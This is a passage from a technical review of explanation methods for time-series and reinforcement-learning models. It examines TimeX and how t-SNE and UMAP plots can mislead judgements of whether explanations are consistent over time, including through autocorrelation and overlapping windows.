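They also tested whether an agent needs all of its memory. The agent had 512 memory elements and played an easier game, in which it collected health packs to survive. They ranked the elements by total activation and set the lower half to zero. Over 100 episodes, the reduced agent survived for an average of 494 steps and collected 37.9 health packs, compared with 504 steps and 37.6 health packs for the full agent.

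This amounts to a sufficiency test of a mask that highlights the 256 most active elements, and the mask passes. But the published comparison includes only the full memory and this half. If the memory is as redundant as Jaunet and colleagues suspect, a random half might have done just as well, and the result would then not be due to choosing the most active elements.

### TimeX and its map of explanations

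*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) contains the plot most similar to a consistency plot. The paper introduces TimeX, a model that explains networks that classify time series, such as electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings of heartbeats. The classifier has an encoder, which turns a recording into a vector z called its embedding, and a predictor, which turns z into a label. TimeX adds a mask generator and a second encoder, and trains them together.

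As in its successor *TimeX++*, the mask generator outputs a probability p_t,k for every time step t and sensor k, and the program draws a random mask from these probabilities during training. The probabilities themselves are the explanation. One part of the training loss pulls every probability towards a chosen value, which Queen and colleagues set to 0.5. Another part penalises differences between neighbouring steps:

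L_con = (1 / (T × d)) Σ_k Σ_t |p_t,k − p_t+1,k|

Here T is the number of time steps and d the number of sensors. Suppose there is one sensor with ten time steps, and the generator gives four steps a probability of 1 and the rest 0. If the four steps form one block in the middle, the probability changes twice and the penalty is 0.2. If no two of them are adjacent and none is the first or last step, it changes eight times and the penalty is 0.8. The penalty therefore steers the generator towards unbroken stretches, which people find easier to read.

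The masked recording then goes to the second encoder, a copy of the original encoder that Queen and colleagues fine-tune on masked recordings. They don't use the original classifier because a recording with pieces missing can be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier might respond unpredictably. Depending on the type of network, they either hide the unselected values from its attention mechanism or replace them with random values typical of that sensor and time step.

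They use masks of zeros and ones at this stage because graded weights can mislead. Suppose a label depends on which value is highest. If the highest value is 10 and gets a weight of 0.5, while an irrelevant value of 2 gets a weight of 1, the weighted values are 5 and 2. The first value is still the highest, so the encoder can still produce the right label, even though the mask ranks the irrelevant value as more important.

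Training a copy creates a new risk, because the copy could come to rely on parts of the recording that the original classifier ignores. TimeX ties the two encoders together with a loss that compares distances:

L_MBC = (1 / N²) Σ_i,j (D(z_i, z_j) − D(z_i^E, z_j^E))²

N is the number of recordings in a training batch, z_i is the classifier's embedding of recording i, and z_i^E is the second encoder's embedding of the masked version. In the experiments, D is cosine similarity. If two heartbeats have a similarity of 0.9 in the classifier's space and 0.4 in the second encoder's space, the pair adds 0.25 to the sum. The two embeddings of a single heartbeat can differ as long as the relations between heartbeats match. A further term compares how much two predicted labels differ under the classifier with how much they differ under TimeX.

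Queen and colleagues call this property "model behavior consistency", meaning agreement between two models across many recordings rather than consistency from one moment to the next.

TimeX also learns landmarks, points in the explainer's space that each stand for a group of similar explanations. They start as a random sample of explanation embeddings. Training then moves them so that, when each explanation is replaced by its nearest landmark, the distances still match those in the classifier's space. This training doesn't change the explanations themselves. Afterwards, TimeX discards landmarks that have no explanations nearby.

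Queen and colleagues used UMAP to plot the explanation embeddings of ECG recordings together with the landmarks. They picked out four landmarks in different regions and displayed the three nearest explanations for two of them. The explanations around one landmark look alike and differ from those around the other. They conclude that landmarks can divide the space into interpretable temporal patterns.

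Each point is a whole recording, so the map can show whether similar heartbeats receive similar explanations, but not whether explanations change smoothly within a heartbeat. An analyst could make a consistency plot from TimeX by treating the probabilities at each time step as a separate vector. But with a single sensor, each vector would be one number, and the neighbouring-step penalty would account for some of the smoothness anyway.

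### What the TimeX results say about smooth and well-organised explanations

Queen and colleagues tested TimeX on four real datasets and four synthetic ones for which they knew the correct explanations. On the synthetic data, they compared it with five other methods using three scores per dataset, and TimeX came first in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Dynamask, which also penalises abrupt changes over time, had the lowest overall score of the six methods on three of the four synthetic datasets. On one of them it scored 0.22, while TimeX scored 0.83 and integrated gradients, which has no smoothness penalty, scored 0.75. Encouraging smooth explanations therefore doesn't ensure that they identify the right time steps.

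On the ECG data, the researchers also trained versions of TimeX with parts changed or removed. They counted an explanation as correct if it highlighted the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, because doctors can detect arrhythmias there. This standard comes from medical knowledge, and a classifier might in principle use other parts of the signal. In the table, precision reflects how much of the highlighted part is correct, recall reflects how much of the correct part is highlighted, and the overall score combines them.

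| Version of TimeX | Overall score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Graded masks instead of zeros and ones | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Standard contrastive loss instead of distance matching | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Label matching only | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Distance matching only | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The last row matters most for anyone who relies on a plot. This version was trained to arrange its explanations the way the classifier arranges its recordings, but not to match the labels. Its high recall and very low precision suggest that it highlights large parts of the recording indiscriminately. A projection of its embeddings might still look well organised, because it was trained to arrange them that way.

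For three of the real datasets, the researchers replaced the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how well the model still classified the data. TimeX did at least as well as Dynamask on all three. On data about boiler faults, the classification score was 27.8% better on average with TimeX's ranking. Both methods also beat a random ranking, a kind of reference point that the half-memory experiment lacked.

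Newer explainers have changed the training more than the form of the explanation. *TimeX++* adds a network called an explanation conditioner, which uses the mask and the recording to generate a new series that embeds the explanation. Its settings still include λ_con, the symbol Queen and colleagues use for the weight on their neighbouring-step penalty. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) describes another explainer that turns a time series into mask probabilities, though it may not be based on TimeX. It is trained for sufficiency and necessity, which correspond roughly to the two faithfulness tests by DeYoung and colleagues. This training targets faithfulness directly, but it also makes a good score on the same tests less surprising.

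Researchers can also compare explanations over time without any projection. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* does this with sliding windows and a numerical definition of consistency. In experiments on five real datasets, all the saliency methods fell short on consistency and robustness to some extent.

### How strongly researchers word their conclusions

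Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from similar plots. *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Chen and Liu, 2023) presents SAR, a method for training agents to ignore distracting backgrounds. The agents control simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, while unrelated videos play behind them. SAR trains the agent's encoder to keep information related to the agent's sequences of actions, on the theory that a moving background won't respond to those actions.

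To check this, the researchers used t-SNE to plot how two encoders represent observations from four episodes. One encoder was trained with SAR and the other with an earlier method, DrQ. They marked three groups of observations, each showing the body in a similar situation against different backgrounds. The points in each group lie close together in the SAR plot but far apart in the DrQ plot. Liang and colleagues write that the visualisation "strongly confirms" their hypothesis that SAR learns better representations.

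Three groups of points are too few to support that wording, and distances across a t-SNE plot can be misleading. Measuring the distances between the original vectors for many such groups would have been more informative. The plot also covers whole encoder states, so it doesn't show which parts of a state the agent uses.

The paper's test scores are better evidence than its plot. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds on two background videos and tested it on 30 new ones. SAR had the highest average score on all six tasks, for example 795 against 672 for the next best method on a reaching task. On the hardest task, its lead was small compared with the variation between seeds, at 67 ± 70 against 43 ± 46. The researchers also calculated how much of its training score each method lost on the new backgrounds, which measures the ability to ignore backgrounds much more directly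 than the plot does. SAR lost the smallest share on most tasks.

*MIRAGE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that operates a phone. The agent is first trained with written reasoning in three parts: what is on the screen, why to take an action, and what the next screen will look like. Later training replaces the text with a few internal vectors called latent slots, so the agent no longer writes out its reasoning. The researchers plotted the slots for 1,012 examples from a version with six slots, grouped into three adjacent pairs, and each pair formed its own cluster.

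In the main text, Yang and colleagues say that the three clusters correspond to the three parts of the written reasoning. In the appendix, they say that the visualisation "does not prove this semantic assignment by itself" and shows only that the slots have a stable organisation by position. They are right to be cautious, because the network could give the slots different vectors just for occupying different places in the sequence, even if every slot mixed all three kinds of reasoning. Overwriting the last pair of slots could show whether predictions of the next screen suffer more than other abilities.

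For their second plot, the researchers subtracted each slot's average vector to remove the effect of position, then coloured the points by the agent's action. Opening an app, swiping and typing occupied fairly distinct regions, while taps spread widely. In a consistency plot, the analyst could similarly subtract the average vector at each time step across episodes, so that a trend common to every episode no longer dominates the plot.

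### How common is overreading?

Studies that use saliency maps to explain agents suggest that researchers often read too much into visual explanations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews such studies and finds that researchers typically make the maps for a single agent in a handful of situations, inspect them by eye and then describe the agent's strategy. A consistency plot covers many more moments, but it can also rely on one agent and one person's interpretation.

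For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers to establish how widespread misuse of these methods is. They then interviewed researchers who had used dimensionality reduction, the family of methods that includes t-SNE and UMAP, to find out why misuse happens, and asked experts in these methods why earlier attempts to prevent it had failed. In the abstract of the 2026 revision, they describe misuse as increasingly common. Their main example is using t-SNE or UMAP to study relationships between clusters, although these projections often distort the distances between clusters.

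Readers of a consistency plot can easily make the mistake that Jeon and colleagues describe. For example, they might conclude that the explanation changed twice as much at step 30 as at step 40 because the line for step 30 is twice as long.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the misuse mainly to practitioners' limited understanding of dimensionality reduction. Most earlier attempts to correct it were academic papers, which Jeon and colleagues find ineffective.

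## What can the projection itself get wrong?

A t-SNE plot can place neighbouring time steps together when their explanations have little in common, and it can separate steps whose explanations are almost the same. Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart in the original data. But someone reading a consistency plot relies on the converse, that points close together in the plot have similar explanations, and this is false in general.

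### What the proofs guarantee

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the algorithm multiplies the input affinities. They proved that each well-separated cluster shrinks quickly in the plot during this phase, but argued only informally that different clusters end up in different places. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that different clusters do end up in different places if they are roughly spherical and far enough apart in the original data.

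t-SNE is useful for a consistency plot. If the explanation highlights one set of units while the agent walks and a very different set while it turns, the highlighted segments form two tight groups, and t-SNE should show both.

However, the guarantee requires every cluster to have at least a tenth of the average number of points per cluster, according to a restatement of the proof in *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026). In a recording of 1,000 steps with five clusters, the average is 200, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of explanation that lasts fewer than 20 steps, even though analysts are often looking for such brief changes.

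The proofs also assume unusual settings. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the exaggeration factor in the proofs grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas the usual value is 12. The guarantees describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, but in Li and Mossel's experiments the plot changed significantly after that.

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Changing the settings or the optimisation method didn't help, because a plot with a better value of the t-SNE objective can show the clusters less clearly. According to Bergam and colleagues, these datasets don't meet the separation conditions in the proofs, so the finding doesn't contradict them. But if real data can have clear clusters without meeting those conditions,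 a consistency plot without clusters is weak evidence that the explanations have none.

### Adding a constant to every distance

Bergam and colleagues studied the converse question of what a clustered plot reveals about the data. Their main results follow from a simple property of the input affinities: adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves them unchanged. To see why, we can split the exponential for each pair of points:

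exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) × exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)

The first factor on the right appears in the numerator of p(j|i) and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. This holds for any bandwidth, so the search for the bandwidth that matches the chosen perplexity gives the same result as before. t-SNE therefore receives the same affinities and can produce the same set of plots.

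The table applies this to the earlier example of step 20 and its three neighbours, with a variance of 2 and C = 100.

| Other step | Squared distance from step 20 | Affinity | Squared distance after adding 100 | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 0.68 | 101 | 0.68 |
| 22 | 4 | 0.32 | 104 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.002 | 125 | 0.002 |

Before the shift, the squared distance from step 20 to step 60 is 25 times the squared distance to step 21. After the shift, it is only about 1.24 times as large, which makes the distance itself just 11% longer. Steps 21 and 60 are now almost equally far from step 20, but t-SNE still treats step 21 as a close neighbour and step 60 as distant.

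Real vectors can have these shifted distances. One way to produce them is to give each step its own extra coordinate, equal to √50 at that step and zero at all others. Any two steps then differ in two of these coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the affinities, because the bandwidths scale by the same factor. So if one method's explanations change ten times as much as another's at every step, but in the same pattern, the two methods have identical plots.

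Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight, widely separated clusters, and a score near 0 means almost no separation.

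Any clustered dataset provably has "impostors", other datasets with the same possible t-SNE plots but silhouette scores as close to zero as we like. At any perplexity, even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 could therefore come from data with almost no separation between clusters.

They also built an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells by the same factor, added 1 to each, and calculated a new set of points with those distances. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data are very hard to tell apart, although the clusters are much less separated in the impostor data. Each cell has the same nearest neighbours, in the same order, in both datasets.

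### What the shift means for explanations

A noisy explanation method can produce a constant shift. Suppose a network has 16,000 features and the method highlights 20 of them at each step. While the agent walks, the method highlights the same five features at every step and picks the other fifteen at random. When the agent turns, the method switches to a different fixed set of five and still picks the rest at random.

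Random choices from so many features rarely overlap, so two masks from the same phase differ in about 30 positions and two from different phases in about 40. If the method had highlighted only the five stable features, these numbers would be 0 and 10. The random features add about 30 to every squared distance, so the plot should look much as it would without them, with one neat cluster for walking and another for turning, even though three-quarters of the explanation changes at every step. The silhouette score of the masks themselves would be about 0.13, compared with 1 for the stable features alone.

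The plot would correctly show that explanations from the same phase are more alike than explanations from different phases, but not whether they are alike enough to be useful. Someone relying on the explanation at step 20 would want to know that most of it will be gone by step 21.

Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant may help filter out noise in high-dimensional data. When they sampled points from two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more nearly equal as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plots looked much the same. A biologist looking for cell types might welcome this, since the noise comes from the measurements. But in a consistency plot, the noise may come from the explanation method, and the analyst is trying to detect it.

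Reducing the vectors with PCA before running t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores in experiments with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. UMAP's plot of the single-cell impostor also looked much like its plot of the real data, although the clusters were in different positions.

### When all the explanations are about equally different

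If a method highlights unrelated features at every step, all the explanations are nearly the same distance apart. This is the worst case for temporal consistency, and t-SNE plots of it are unreliable. Bergam and colleagues proved that tiny changes to such data can produce any plot that t-SNE can produce for that number of points. In one example, they started with 200 points that were all one unit apart and got strikingly different plots by changing the distances by at most about 1%.

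Li and Mossel found that when all the distances in the data are exactly equal, the best plot by t-SNE's own objective places every point at the same spot. They also proved that when all the bandwidths are equal, the best plot of a large random sample from a high-dimensional sphere squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny region.

Taken literally, this would make the least consistent explanation look the most consistent. But plotting software usually rescales the axes to fill the page, so the analyst would probably see a magnified arrangement with little meaning. Gradient descent may also stop at a different arrangement. Either way, the analyst couldn't rely on the plot to show that the explanations had nothing in common.

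### Hidden outliers and harmful additions

Suppose the agent's explanation is steady except at step 40, where the method highlights ten units it never highlights again. The analyst would hope to see step 40 as a point far from all the others, with one long line leading to it and another leading back.

t-SNE has difficulty showing outliers. However remote a point is in the original data, its affinities for the other points, p(j|i), must add up to 1, so the algorithm always treats some points as its neighbours and pulls it towards them. For example, a mask from step 40 that shares no units with any other mask is equally far from all of them. If it instead shares a single unit with just one mask, from step 200, that mask becomes its nearest neighbour, and t-SNE may place the two points side by side.

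Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip that separates it from the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that this ratio can't be much above 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot with many points, whatever the data. If the other points span 20 units, this limit still allows an obvious gap of about 65 units. Their experiments are more worrying, because the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, which is a gap of 4 units in the same plot, and the outlier sometimes appeared among the other points.

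One experiment used data on the financial activity of 5,050 users, 50 of whom had committed fraud. The fraudulent users were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the other users, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP also hides outliers, and tends to place them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does. In a consistency plot, t-SNE could likewise place an erratic explanation at step 40 close to those at steps 39 and 41, so that only short lines join them.

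One well-placed extra point can make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, though PCA still showed them.

The added point does so much damage because it is a hub, the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. In 2,000 dimensions, the squared distance from a point to the centre of its cloud is only about half the squared distance to another point in the cloud. Much of each point's affinity therefore goes to the hub, and less goes to the rest of its own cluster. At a perplexity of 1, all of it goes to the hub, and Bergam and colleagues proved that adding one point can then make a clustered dataset and a completely unclustered one indistinguishable to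 t-SNE.

One failed explanation could blur a whole consistency plot. In the example with 16,000 features, suppose the method highlights nothing at one step. The empty mask differs from every other mask in 20 positions, while masks from the same phase differ from each other in about 30, so the empty mask becomes a hub, the nearest neighbour of every other step. With ten phases of 100 steps each and a perplexity of 30, each of those steps would give the empty mask nearly half of its affinity. It is therefore worth checking for empty masks before running t-SNE. The problem is smaller for the steadier agent in the room, because its masks share nine of their ten units and are much closer to each other than to an empty mask.

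### Perplexity

The choice of perplexity can make a t-SNE plot show clusters that aren't in the data. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots 500 random points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. The plot seems to show dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but at 30 the points spread out evenly, which is closer to the truth.

Low perplexities are especially risky in a consistency plot. When an explanation drifts steadily, a perplexity of 2 covers little more than the steps just before and after each point, so the plot may show small clumps of a few successive steps each. An analyst could mistake these for distinct phases of the agent's behaviour, even though the explanation never changed abruptly.

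Higher perplexities have problems too. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed these distances well, but when they increased each cluster to 200 points, none of the perplexities they tried did. A setting that works for one episode may therefore fail when the analyst adds more episodes.

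The size of a cluster on the plot is also unreliable at ordinary settings. Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size because t-SNE gives each point its own bandwidth, which expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones. If the agent's explanation is ten times more erratic during turns than during straight walking, the two stretches may still look equally compact. The plot would then hide the kind of difference in consistency within a run that it is meant to reveal.

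### Random seeds and starting positions

The same data and settings can also produce different plots when the starting positions change. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2 on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. Two runs showed a closed loop, and the other three broke it in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs gave essentially the same picture.

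Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, got a similar result at default settings. They sampled 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From random starting positions, t-SNE produced a knot, and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both produced a circle when t-SNE started from a PCA projection and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, which arranges points using a graph of their neighbours.

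An explanation that drifts slowly traces a curve. If an agent walks laps of a room and its explanation changes gradually over each lap, the highlighted segments form a rough circle. If t-SNE tears that circle, two successive steps end up far apart in the plot, and the analyst might mistake the long line between them for a sudden change in the explanation.

Kobak and Linderman also measured reproducibility on three large single-cell datasets. They plotted random samples of 200,000 cells and scored how closely the cells' positions correlated with their positions in a plot of the full dataset, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

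| Method and starting positions | Samusik dataset | Wong dataset | Han dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE from PCA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| t-SNE from random positions | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| UMAP from random positions | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Earlier researchers concluded from these datasets that UMAP was more reproducible than t-SNE. The table suggests that the difference came from the starting positions. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation: UMAP's optimisation mainly refines local detail, so it can't recover a large-scale layout missing from the starting positions.

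Starting t-SNE from PCA makes sense, but a reproducible plot can still be inaccurate. On the Han dataset, t-SNE started from PCA scored 0.92 for reproducibility, but the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the plot was only 0.28. An analyst who runs t-SNE ten times from the same PCA projection and gets similar plots has therefore learned little about whether they are accurate.

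The analyst also cannot always rely on the t-SNE objective to rule out a torn plot. Calder and colleagues studied a simplified version of t-SNE with a very large number of points, where both the data and the plot are one-dimensional. They proved that it has one best smooth arrangement, but also infinitely many broken ones that are equally good in a certain mathematical sense. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) found that data with rotational symmetry has infinitely many truly different arrangements at which gradient descent could stop. Some of these tear the data or contain false clusters. Their main result depends on two conjectures that have so far been proved only in special cases, but it fits what Wattenberg and colleagues saw with the knot.

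### The case for using the plots anyway

Biologists have argued about whether such distortions make two-dimensional plots useless. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that it is unclear which properties of the data a plot will preserve, and that the same data can lead to contradictory interpretations. They consider the plots of limited use even for exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that this criticism relies on poor measures of quality. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances in single-cell data. But when they measured whether cells keep their neighbours and stay with others of their type, they found that the plots carry useful biological information.

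The reply is convincing for exploration. A biologist who notices an unexpected group of cells can go back to the original measurements and check what those cells have in common. An analyst could likewise use a consistency plot to find moments in an episode that deserve a closer look, and an occasional false cluster would only waste some time.

The defence is weaker when the plot is the evidence. Measuring temporal consistency means measuring the distance between explanations at different steps, and both sides agree that t-SNE plots don't preserve distances. They also preserve neighbourhoods only partly. Mohebi and colleagues (2026) note in *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE* that even good t-SNE plots can miss many of a point's true neighbours.

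Some false neighbours are unavoidable with any method. Li and Mossel show that when many points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, every map to a bounded region of the plane gives almost all of them at least one false neighbour. There is not enough room on the plane. A short line between two successive steps is therefore only a hint that their explanations are similar, even when the plot's settings are chosen carefully.

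### Replacing t-SNE with a learned map

Some researchers have tried to avoid t-SNE's instability by training a network to do the projection. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) did this in *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* for agents that play Procgen games, where a program generates new levels so that the agent rarely sees the same scene twice. They trained a small network alongside each agent to map the agent's internal features to a point on a plane. A second component assigns each point to the nearest of eight learned cluster centres, and the agent receives that cluster's number as an extra input.

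The projection network learns by matching similarities between pairs of states, much as t-SNE does, but it uses the same formula for the features and for the points on the plane. For two states at distance d, the similarity is proportional to

(1 + d² / 20)^(−10.5)

Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 states from the game CoinRun to compare their learned map with t-SNE. The t-SNE plot changed drastically when they removed half of the states, and it changed again when they used a different random seed. On the learned map, removing half of the states did not move the others.

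Once training is over, the network is a fixed formula, so the position of one state doesn't depend on the seed or on which other states are in the plot. This is convenient, and PCA offers it too, but it also means the result was guaranteed. A harder test would be to retrain the network from a different seed and see whether the new map agreed with the old one.

The formula has another advantage that the researchers don't mention. Because it has no adjustable bandwidth, the ratio between two similarities changes when every squared distance grows by the same amount. With squared distances of 1 and 25, the nearer state's similarity is about 3,000 times the farther one's. Adding 100 to both squared distances reduces the ratio to about 7. In t-SNE, with the bandwidth used earlier, the ratio stays at about 400. A map trained with this formula should therefore be less likely to hide the kind of noise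 that t-SNE doesn't show.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 people to watch video clips grouped by cluster and rate how much they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill. The average rating was between 4.1 and 4.3 on a five-point scale, depending on the game. This suggests that the clusters are meaningful to people, although the ratings would be easier to interpret if they could be compared with ratings for clips cut at random.

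The main drawback for a consistency plot is that the module changes the agent it is supposed to describe. Zhang and colleagues say that training the module and agent together makes clusters denser in the agent's own features as well as on the map. The agents scored about as well as ordinary ones, but some of the tight clustering in the plot comes from the joint training. An analyst could avoid this by leaving the agent unchanged and training a separate projection network on the highlighted segments.

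Such a network might still draw a poor plot. *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025) tested parametric UMAP, which trains a network to produce UMAP-style plots, on simple datasets for which the researchers knew what a good plot should look like. In some cases, parametric UMAP drew separate clusters on top of each other. A network like this would repeat the mistake every time the analyst used it, so two unrelated explanations could overlap in every plot.

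## Would neighbouring steps look alike whatever was highlighted?

Even an error-free projection could give false reassurance. A network's activations usually change little from one time step to the next, so almost any fixed selection of units will have similar values at neighbouring steps. This similarity, called autocorrelation, is the strongest alternative explanation for a consistent-looking plot, because a method that had found nothing would produce much the same plot.

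### Fifty slowly changing units

An invented version of our agent shows how large the effect can be. Its 50 hidden units are independent of one another, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between a unit's values is 0.95 at neighbouring steps, 0.95² two steps apart, and so on towards zero. If ρ is the correlation between a unit's values at steps t and u, the expected squared difference is

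E(h_t − h_u)² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

For a single unit, the expected squared difference is 0.1 between neighbouring steps and about 2 between distant ones. If the method always highlights the same ten arbitrary units, the expected squared distance between highlighted segments is ten times as large, or 1 for neighbouring steps and about 20 for distant ones. The plot would show a smooth trail whichever ten units the method had picked.

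Now suppose the method chooses afresh at every step, highlighting each unit with probability 0.2, and we set the other units to zero. Each unit contributes m_t h_t to the vector, where m_t is 1 or 0, and the expected square of this contribution is 0.2. The contributions at two different steps are both non-zero only if the method picks the unit both times, which has a probability of 0.04, so their product averages 0.04ρ. The expected squared difference for one unit is therefore

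E(m_t h_t − m_u h_u)² = 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.04ρ = 0.4 − 0.08ρ

The expected squared difference per unit is 0.324 for neighbouring steps and 0.4 for distant steps. Over 50 units, the expected squared distances are 16.2 and 20, so neighbouring steps are only slightly closer together than distant ones.

In both cases, the expected squared distance between neighbouring steps is 20(1 − sρ), where s is the share of units highlighted at one step that are also highlighted at the other. A fixed choice has s = 1, and a fresh choice has s = 0.2. If a method keeps nine of its ten units from one step to the next but otherwise picks arbitrarily, the expected squared distance is 2.9. The check can therefore detect erratic highlighting, but not an arbitrary choice that stays the same.

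A t-SNE plot may not reveal even the erratic highlighting. With a fresh choice at every step, each expected squared distance is 16 plus a fifth of what it would be with a fixed choice. Neither the added constant nor the common scale factor affects a t-SNE plot. In a network of 50 units, the plot would still reveal the erratic highlighting, because random variation breaks up the trail. The squared distance between two distant steps has a standard deviation of about 8, while the expected difference between distant steps and neighbours is only 3.8. With 5,000 independent units, however, the difference would be 380 and the standard deviation only about 80, so random highlighting could produce nearly as tidy a trail as a fixed choice.

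Plotting the masks without the values doesn't avoid the problem, because many methods compute their masks from the activations. For example, a rule that highlights the ten units with the largest activations would highlight about eight of the same units at neighbouring steps, but only about two of the same units at distant steps. Its masks would form a trail even though the rule ignores what the agent does.

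### How similar are neighbouring activations in real networks?

In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured autocorrelation in five language models. They centred each layer's activations, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, and computed c(τ), the average dot product between activations τ tokens apart. The average squared distance between those activations is then 2 − 2c(τ), so c(τ) can be converted directly into distances for a plot of the full activations.

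Autocorrelation, summed over all lags, grew fairly steadily with depth. An arbitrary mask would therefore tend to look more consistent in a late layer than in an early one, and an analyst comparing layers could mistake the extra consistency for a sign of a better explanation.

Some of this similarity doesn't depend on the order of events. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text, a component shared by the whole text remained. In a consistency plot, a similar component would group the steps of one episode even if their order carried no information. The analyst can remove it by subtracting each episode's average vector. After the equivalent correction in the language models, autocorrelation levelled off in the second half of the network instead of continuing to rise.

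The remaining similarity often reflects information that the network carries forward. The researchers trained a small transformer on artificial sentences generated from hidden symbols. Each hidden symbol generates a pair of symbols, and each of those generates another pair, down to the words. In one layer, autocorrelation fell in steps at the lags where two positions stopped sharing a hidden symbol. The network's codes for these shared symbols accounted for 55–95% of the autocorrelation.

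In the pretrained models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a small number of active features. Removing one long-lasting feature from a stretch of text reduced autocorrelation there by 3–13%, compared with less than 1% for a short-lived feature. But these measurements don't show whether the lasting information affects the model's output.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes a way to split each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part. An analyst could apply the mask to the novel part alone, which should remove much of what the network carries forward. However, a faithful explanation may depend on the predictable part, so a disorderly plot of the novel part wouldn't be evidence against the explanation.

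### Overlapping windows

Many time-series models take as input a window of recent measurements that slides forward one measurement at a time. If the window holds 20 measurements, neighbouring windows share 19. Even if the measurements are pure noise, the average over one window has a correlation of 19/20, or 0.95, with the average over the next. This correlation comes entirely from the overlap, and it is the same as the one in our invented network.

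Explanation methods can also add overlap between neighbouring steps. WinIT, a comparison method in *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series*, slides a window along the series and scores each position by how much the model's output changes when the window is masked. Two windows that share most of their contents are likely to get similar scores.

A simple check is to redraw the plot using only steps at least one window length apart. If the trail disappears, overlap between windows may have caused it, though the explanation may also have changed for good reasons over the longer gap.

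Overlap between windows can also make a steady explanation look erratic. If the mask refers to positions within the window and the method keeps highlighting a single spike, the highlighted position moves back by one at every step. Successive masks then share no highlighted positions, although they mark the same spike. Converting window positions back to the original times before comparing masks avoids this problem.

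### Explanations made to be smooth

Some explainers pass the check partly because they are designed to. TimeX, for example, penalises differences between neighbouring steps. EXCAP, the system in *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series*, has four design goals, one of which is smooth variation over time. It smooths a map of attention scores, cuts the series where attention changes sharply, and highlights the pieces with high average attention, so each highlighted piece is an unbroken stretch.

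EXCAP's training also shapes the plot. One loss pushes the vectors for highlighted and background segments apart, and another encourages compact clusters. In the t-SNE plot, highlighted segments form compact clusters and background segments are spread out. The paper attributes this pattern to the two losses, so the plot mainly confirms that training worked.

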